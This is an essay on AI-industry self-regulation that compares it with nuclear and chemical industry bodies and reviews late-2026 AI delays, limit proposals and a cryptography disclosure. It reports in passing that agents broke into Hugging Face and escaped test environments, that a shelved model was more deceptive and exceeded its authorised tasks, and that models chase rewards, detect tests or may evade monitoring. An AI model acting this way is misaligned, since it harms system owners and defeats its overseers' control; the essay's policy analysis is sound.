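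The narrow exemption seems easy to justify, since customers lose nothing when companies warn each other about attacks. A broad one would be more dangerous without a public agency to supervise it, because the largest companies could cite safety as a reason for agreements that protect their lead. It would also be of limited use in the competition with China, because an American exemption would not protect a Chinese company at home. China's Anti-Monopoly Law specifically forbids competitors to agree on restricting the development of new technology, although it allows exceptions for some public purposes. A joint slowdown by American and Chinese developers would therefore probably need approval from both governments.

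### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but corrected it in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote a memo warning that this could happen again under worse conditions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

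American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Part of its job was to prevent this kind of failure by collecting fault reports from every plant and sending out the lessons. The Forum does something similar with jailbreaks. But INPO also visits the plants to check whether they have acted on those lessons.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant for two weeks to watch operators work and check the plant's equipment and training. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, so they can take good ideas home. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting every year. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how embarrassing this could be for an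 executive whose plant had done badly.

The other executives had good reasons to care. About 100 planned reactors were cancelled after Three Mile Island, and the government issued no new licence for 32 years, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). Federal law also makes the owners of all reactors help pay if the damages from an accident at one reactor exceed its own insurance. Each owner could now owe more than $150 million per reactor.

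Insurance gives INPO further power. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Membership is officially voluntary, but a utility that wants to run a reactor has little choice but to join. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the federal regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The safety record improved greatly. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the early 2000s it had none. Plants also produced more of the electricity they were capable of producing, 56 per cent in 1980 and around 90 per cent since 2000. No American plant has had another accident as serious as Three Mile Island.

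It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after 1979, and all the utilities joined INPO, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Jeff Place of INPO gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit, in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Industry testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2009) stressed that no commercial plant had injured a member of the public with radiation in more than 50 years, but that period includes two decades before INPO existed, so the record is not evidence of INPO's effect.

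Safety and profit also went together more often in nuclear power than they do in AI. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so preventing faults made its owner money. INPO rarely had to persuade a utility to give up a profitable product. An AI developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure failed for years at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company, the plant's owner, of serious problems there, but the company's executives did little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping and playing video games in the control room.

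In early 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, then bypassed the company's executives and told its board that the plant was badly managed and an embarrassment to the industry. The company's chairman and president soon left their jobs. The plant did not start producing power again until 1989, and the NRC fined the company $1.25 million.

INPO had known about the plant's troubles long before the shutdown but could not make the company fix them. The NRC could close the plant, but the company's leadership might not have changed so quickly without the industry's criticism. The case therefore supports having both expert peer review and a regulator, rather than relying on peers alone.

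Inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage as it grew over several years.

INPO may now be losing influence over new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several companies developing new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join. The AI industry already has this problem. Meta's chief executive opposes the planned standards body, and xAI does not belong to the Forum.

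### Chemical makers and Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical makers later adopted Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Nash points out that trade associations set codes like these in industries that people consider dangerous or don't trust. Members of the main chemical association had to join, but during the 1990s the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

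King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They followed about 1,500 companies with more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, the years just before and after the programme began. They used the reports that federal law already required plants to make on how much of each toxic chemical they released, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. For each year they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

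This mattered because pollution was falling across the whole industry. Suppose a typical plant cut its releases from 100 units to 70 while a member's plant of the same kind went from 100 to 80. The member could truthfully advertise a 20 per cent reduction even though its plant now polluted more than the typical one.

King and Lenox found that this had broadly happened. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much to earn it. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that taking part cost little and nobody enforced the rules (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

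The comparison could mislead, because companies that chose to join may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution. Economists who later corrected for this, using data up to 2001, still found that membership increased pollution, with members' plants releasing about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme. But in separate work on accidents, the same economists found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 70 per cent.

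These results are compatible. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, so managers have good reason to use advice on preventing one. They have less reason to act on pollution, which mostly harms people outside the plant. If AI companies behave similarly, they will make good use of warnings about jailbreaks and theft, which threaten their own business, but will be slower to act on dangers that mainly affect others, especially if acting means delaying a product.

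The chemical association later required outside certification. Andrew King, citing a government report in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says his research with Lenox helped improve the programme. King thinks self-regulation works best when members fear government regulation or pressure from outside groups, and when independent people check what they do. The evidence on pollution and accidents mostly predates the association's changes, so it can't be used to measure how much those changes helped.

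### How AI companies compare

| | US nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI companies in the United States | AI companies in the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Peer teams about every two years | None by outsiders | Voluntary government tests and promised audits | No mutual inspection |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment among peers, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | None spelled out | None known in the Forum; fines under some state law | None in common |
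| Shared fate | Strong, partly because the law pools liability | A shared reputation | Partial | Weak, because one side may gain from the other's failure |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a plant | Government enforced pollution law but not the codes | Federal powers with few settled rules | No regulator over both |

American AI companies resemble the chemical makers of the 1990s more than they resemble nuclear operators. The audits in September's White House accord and the planned standards body could change that, but only if the auditors examine unreleased models and each company learns how the others did. INPO's experience suggests that the results would not have to be public. Showing them to the chief executives of competing developers might be enough to embarrass the weakest companies, although those executives would also learn how close their rivals were to a release.

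Sharing information is more likely to cost a company customers in AI than it was in nuclear power. In 1979 most American utilities were monopolies in their own regions, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, sell to the same customers. They could reduce the risk by having independent inspectors report on safeguards and security but omit test scores that show how capable a model is.

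American AI companies are also only partly affected by each other's failures. A disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them, as it nearly did for nuclear power. But when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, its competitors could keep selling theirs, and California sued only OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Congress could align the companies' interests more closely by making every frontier developer help pay for a disaster that any of them caused. The companies would then have a financial reason to inspect each other, and insurers would have a reason to demand those inspections.

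Such a law could apply to Chinese companies that do business in the United States, but it would be hard to enforce against one that only publishes its model weights from Beijing. Between the United States and China, an accident might even have the opposite effect, because if a Chinese developer had to stop work after a disaster, some people in Washington would see a chance to extend the American lead.

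Self-regulation also needs a government that is ready to step in. Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, suggested that the oil industry might copy INPO, but said the new body should be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The US government has shown that it can stop an AI model, but companies cannot easily predict when it will, whereas nuclear operators know much more precisely what could make them lose their licences. The government has also so far declined to support the standards body.

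A 1992 court ruling also helped INPO by letting the NRC keep the institute's voluntary reports confidential. Meserole has asked for similar clarity on when the public could obtain safety information that AI companies give to the government. Without that clarity, companies may put less in writing.

No government can step in to regulate both American and Chinese developers if self-regulation fails. The nuclear industry faced the same problem after Chernobyl. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends engineers from one country to review plants in another. Chinese operators belong to it. The association has no power to close a plant, and it increased the frequency of its reviews only after the Fukushima disaster in 2011.

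AI developers could copy part of this without opening their laboratories to competitors. DeepSeek and OpenAI are unlikely to let each other's engineers examine an unreleased model, because they compete, unlike a nuclear operator in China and one in Pennsylvania. But they could exchange accounts of how agents escaped from test environments and how staff stopped them, much as nuclear operators exchange reports of stuck valves. Each company could then check its own precautions, and its own government would have to make sure that it did.

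## Delays and limits announced by AI companies in late 2026

Between September and December 2026, OpenAI shelved a model, Anthropic delayed a training run, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable AI may become, and the two companies jointly withheld the details of a discovery in cryptography. They mostly acted on their own tests and judgement rather than on anything a competitor had told them, although an accident at OpenAI seems to have influenced Anthropic.

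### The model OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

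OpenAI's decision to give up a release it had already planned is good evidence of self-restraint. The information came from its own tests, and no rival is known to have played a part. The sacrifice was probably moderate, though, because customers already had two new versions of GPT-6, released on 22 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Businesses would also have been wary of a model that exceeded its instructions, especially so soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

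### Anthropic's delay and what prompted it

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

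Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is a small first step against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without human guidance.

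Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's judgment that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company could then provide. He said that no security or safety incident had caused it. By his account, the information behind that judgment came from inside the company.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, however, Amodei (2026) had called on developers to slow down because of an accident at a rival company. Another reason was that AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, identifies the accident as the Hugging Face break-in. METR had published its investigation of the break-in 17 days before Amodei's essay. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

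So information about hazards at one developer reached the head of another and helped persuade him to ask for a slower pace. The findings were public, so Anthropic needed no private channel to learn from them. It is less certain that the essay led to the delay, because eleven weeks passed between them and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in that time.

METR, an outside evaluator, had also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It told Anthropic that it estimated the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase.

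Rivals learned much less from this exercise than Anthropic did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it wanted to remove anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

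### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, think the delay matters far less. They estimate that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

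They reason that Anthropic will keep doing research while it waits. Its staff and AI agents can keep looking for better training methods and testing them at a smaller scale, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they have found by then. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model could come out six weeks late even if the most dangerous capabilities arrived only days late. In the competition with China, six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead that Raschka found in early December, while two or three days is about 3 per cent of it.

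The same forecasters think the 14-day wait could do more. If it applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait affects every new model instead of one, and it stops a better model from immediately speeding up research on the next one.

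Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would cause a delay of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. His estimate assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. All these estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than the length of each delay.

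### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

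They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and the proposal itself did not hold back any development. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a requirement to prove safeguards could stop a developer that had none. But a rising limit cannot delay anyone until it has a number and somebody to judge the safeguards.

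The proposal had begun a week earlier, on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own data and suggested limits based partly on perplexity (Reuters, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). OpenAI did not attribute the proposal to information from a competitor.

### Perplexity as a measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the right piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

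Pachocki chose it for several reasons. It summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, which keeps falling as models improve, whereas scores on most benchmarks reach a ceiling. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

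Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for sharing data that developers rarely reveal, responded "in kind" with Anthropic's own loss figures going back to 2023, and gave three reasons for not basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, gives the figures Kaplan used for four older OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of general capability.

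| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also did not track capability across three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140.5 while their loss stayed at 0.279. METR had noticed in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that its models' capability scores had not sped up as much.

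Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss worse than it needs to be. They could change how they wind down the end of pretraining, for example, or train the model partly towards some goal other than predicting the next piece of text. The finished model might be just as good, and customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would sacrifice almost nothing. Making a model look weak on an index of capabilities is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors might catch the lie.

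The third objection is that a developer who reached the limit could take a smaller pretrained model and put it through much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better.

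Kaplan admits that this evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. OpenAI reasonably worries that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan answers that the models used as monitors will also improve.

Kaplan's first objection seems to rule out using loss alone. But Pachocki had suggested combining loss with "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants more attention to how much of the work of building new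 models is done by AI, and to whether monitoring is improving.

Anthropic had published some figures of this kind in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

Computing power is becoming a poor basis for limits. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that threshold to define a frontier model. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. This also supports Lifland's point about the six-week delay, because Anthropic can keep improving its algorithms while the large run is on hold.

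### What rivals learned from the exchange

Pachocki and Kaplan exchanged capability information to promote restraint, and they did it in public, where every competitor could read it. Kaplan's charts included three models that Anthropic had not released. The one from August already had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The newest scored 186.3 on the capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is a larger gain than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

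A reader in Beijing could therefore learn that the American lead was larger than the public models suggested. 机器之心 mentioned the powerful internal models in its headline and described loss curves as among the most sensitive information a laboratory has. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted METR's report to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic evidently thought that loss figures revealed less about its methods than the redacted material did, or that a discussion of limits was worth the risk.

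The two companies still can't tell from these figures which of them is ahead. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and its numbers are on a different scale from Anthropic's. Anthropic also had no capability score for OpenAI's latest unreleased model. To set a common limit, the companies would have to measure loss on the same text or give the same evaluators access to their unreleased models. Each company has an interest in which measure they choose, because whichever is ahead on that measure would have to stop first.

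No developer is known to have slowed down because of the figures. But within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed something it had long kept secret, which suggests that one company's openness can prompt another's.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said that while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it on "what to disclose and when", and limited access to the findings. They did not name the affected algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

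Three federal bodies had already made part of this public on 2 December, when they announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice the same day. The companies' statement three days later was calmer. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took it as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption was imminent.

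Both companies gave up the credit researchers normally earn for publishing such a result. They also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, though the safeguards may inconvenience some legitimate researchers. They did not promise to stop looking for weaknesses or to hold back more capable models. They defended the testing by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The restraint therefore applied to publication, and it was not entirely the companies' own decision because the government had a say in it.

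It is unclear when Anthropic and OpenAI learned of each other's findings. If they knew early, they would have had good reason to warn people, because a third laboratory will probably find a weakness that two have found within months of each other. The companies hinted at this when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The statement was a warning to Chinese organisations, which can protect themselves without the secret methods by moving to the newer post-quantum standards. Those standards are public and rest on different mathematics. Chinese researchers also now know that there are weaknesses to find, but not where. Anthropic revealed less this time than it did about Claude Mythos Preview in April, when it published test scores along with its warning. Nothing public indicates that Washington told Beijing about the weaknesses before 2 December.

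### Acting alone, and the problem of China

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had doubted that pausing alone would achieve much. It said a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider discussion it thought was missing. In November it acted alone anyway, but only for a few weeks and without stopping its research.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to think other companies might follow. He tells new hires at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies soon become more interested in it. He calls this a race to the top and thinks it works best when Anthropic leads the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also makes its rivals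 hurry towards superintelligence.

Amodei thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he praised the White House for agreeing to the incident channel. He also supports three bills intended to restrict China further. His position makes sense if a larger lead gives American developers time to be careful. Chinese officials may reasonably see it as a request for cooperation from a company that also wants to hold their country back.

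Altman and Brockman present competition more favourably, writing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They acknowledge that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. They propose that developers agree on limits, which would be hard to arrange during a lawsuit accusing four American companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. Perhaps for that reason, in Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each company adopts the common limits individually.

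Lifland and his colleagues think Amodei is too optimistic about what the United States can do alone. They believe making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. They want American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

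A pause in research would be a much stronger signal to Beijing than Anthropic's delay, because it would use up more of the lead. But Chinese officials would need a way to confirm that the research had stopped, which would be hard because computers running experiments look much like computers serving customers.

### How other developers responded

According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay within about two days, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, while the White House objected. None of the three executives is known to have announced a delay at the time, although OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks later because of the model's test results.

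The November proposals have had fewer replies. Kaplan's article is the only detailed public answer a competitor has given to OpenAI's idea of a shared measure. Google has not publicly responded to either company or released comparable loss figures, although some people online have called on it to do so. Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI also seem to have said nothing about the new limits.

No Chinese developer is known to have responded either. DeepSeek published its risk policy on 3 December, three days after the American announcements, and MiniMax kept some capabilities out of its new model that month. Neither company is known to have mentioned Anthropic or OpenAI as a reason, and DeepSeek must have been working on its policy before 30 November, although the timing could suggest influence.

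### Whether the restraint was real

Sceptics point out that restraint suits these companies well. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after selling shares to the public, and the share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. In September, Karpf (2026) had remarked in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. Karpf also thinks that voluntary monitoring is weak because nobody can punish a company that ignores it, whereas bank regulators can impose serious penalties.

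The companies were also under legal and political pressure. California had sued OpenAI two weeks before the November proposals, and Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift while calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects regulation has good reason to show it can behave responsibly, and perhaps to influence the law. One reader of StanislavKrym's post observed that the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took office.

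Another reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a new model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, make this more plausible because they show that Anthropic had a new and much stronger internal model in November. The company could have used the break in pretraining to improve that model without giving up much.

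Roger Dearnaley, replying to the same post, argued that the delay was only part of what Anthropic was giving up, since it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and improving its security. He added that slowing down a little while urging everyone to slow down is rational for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. A third commenter thought a fake pause would be risky after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it.

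The share price only weakly supports the sceptics' view, because many things can move a newly listed company's shares and investors may like a cautious company. A measure that brings good publicity can also make a model safer. The pause on general release is probably the most costly of Anthropic's three measures, because it keeps a stronger model from paying customers, but the company has not said how much revenue it expects to lose.

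The evaluators who have roughly the same access as Anthropic's employees could settle part of the dispute by checking in January whether pretraining stayed on hold, how the company used the computing power, and whether security had improved. Under the terms of its October assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence even when it couldn't publish that evidence. These checks and disclosures might satisfy OpenAI or a California regulator, but a Chinese developer would have to trust an American organisation's account of records the developer could not see.
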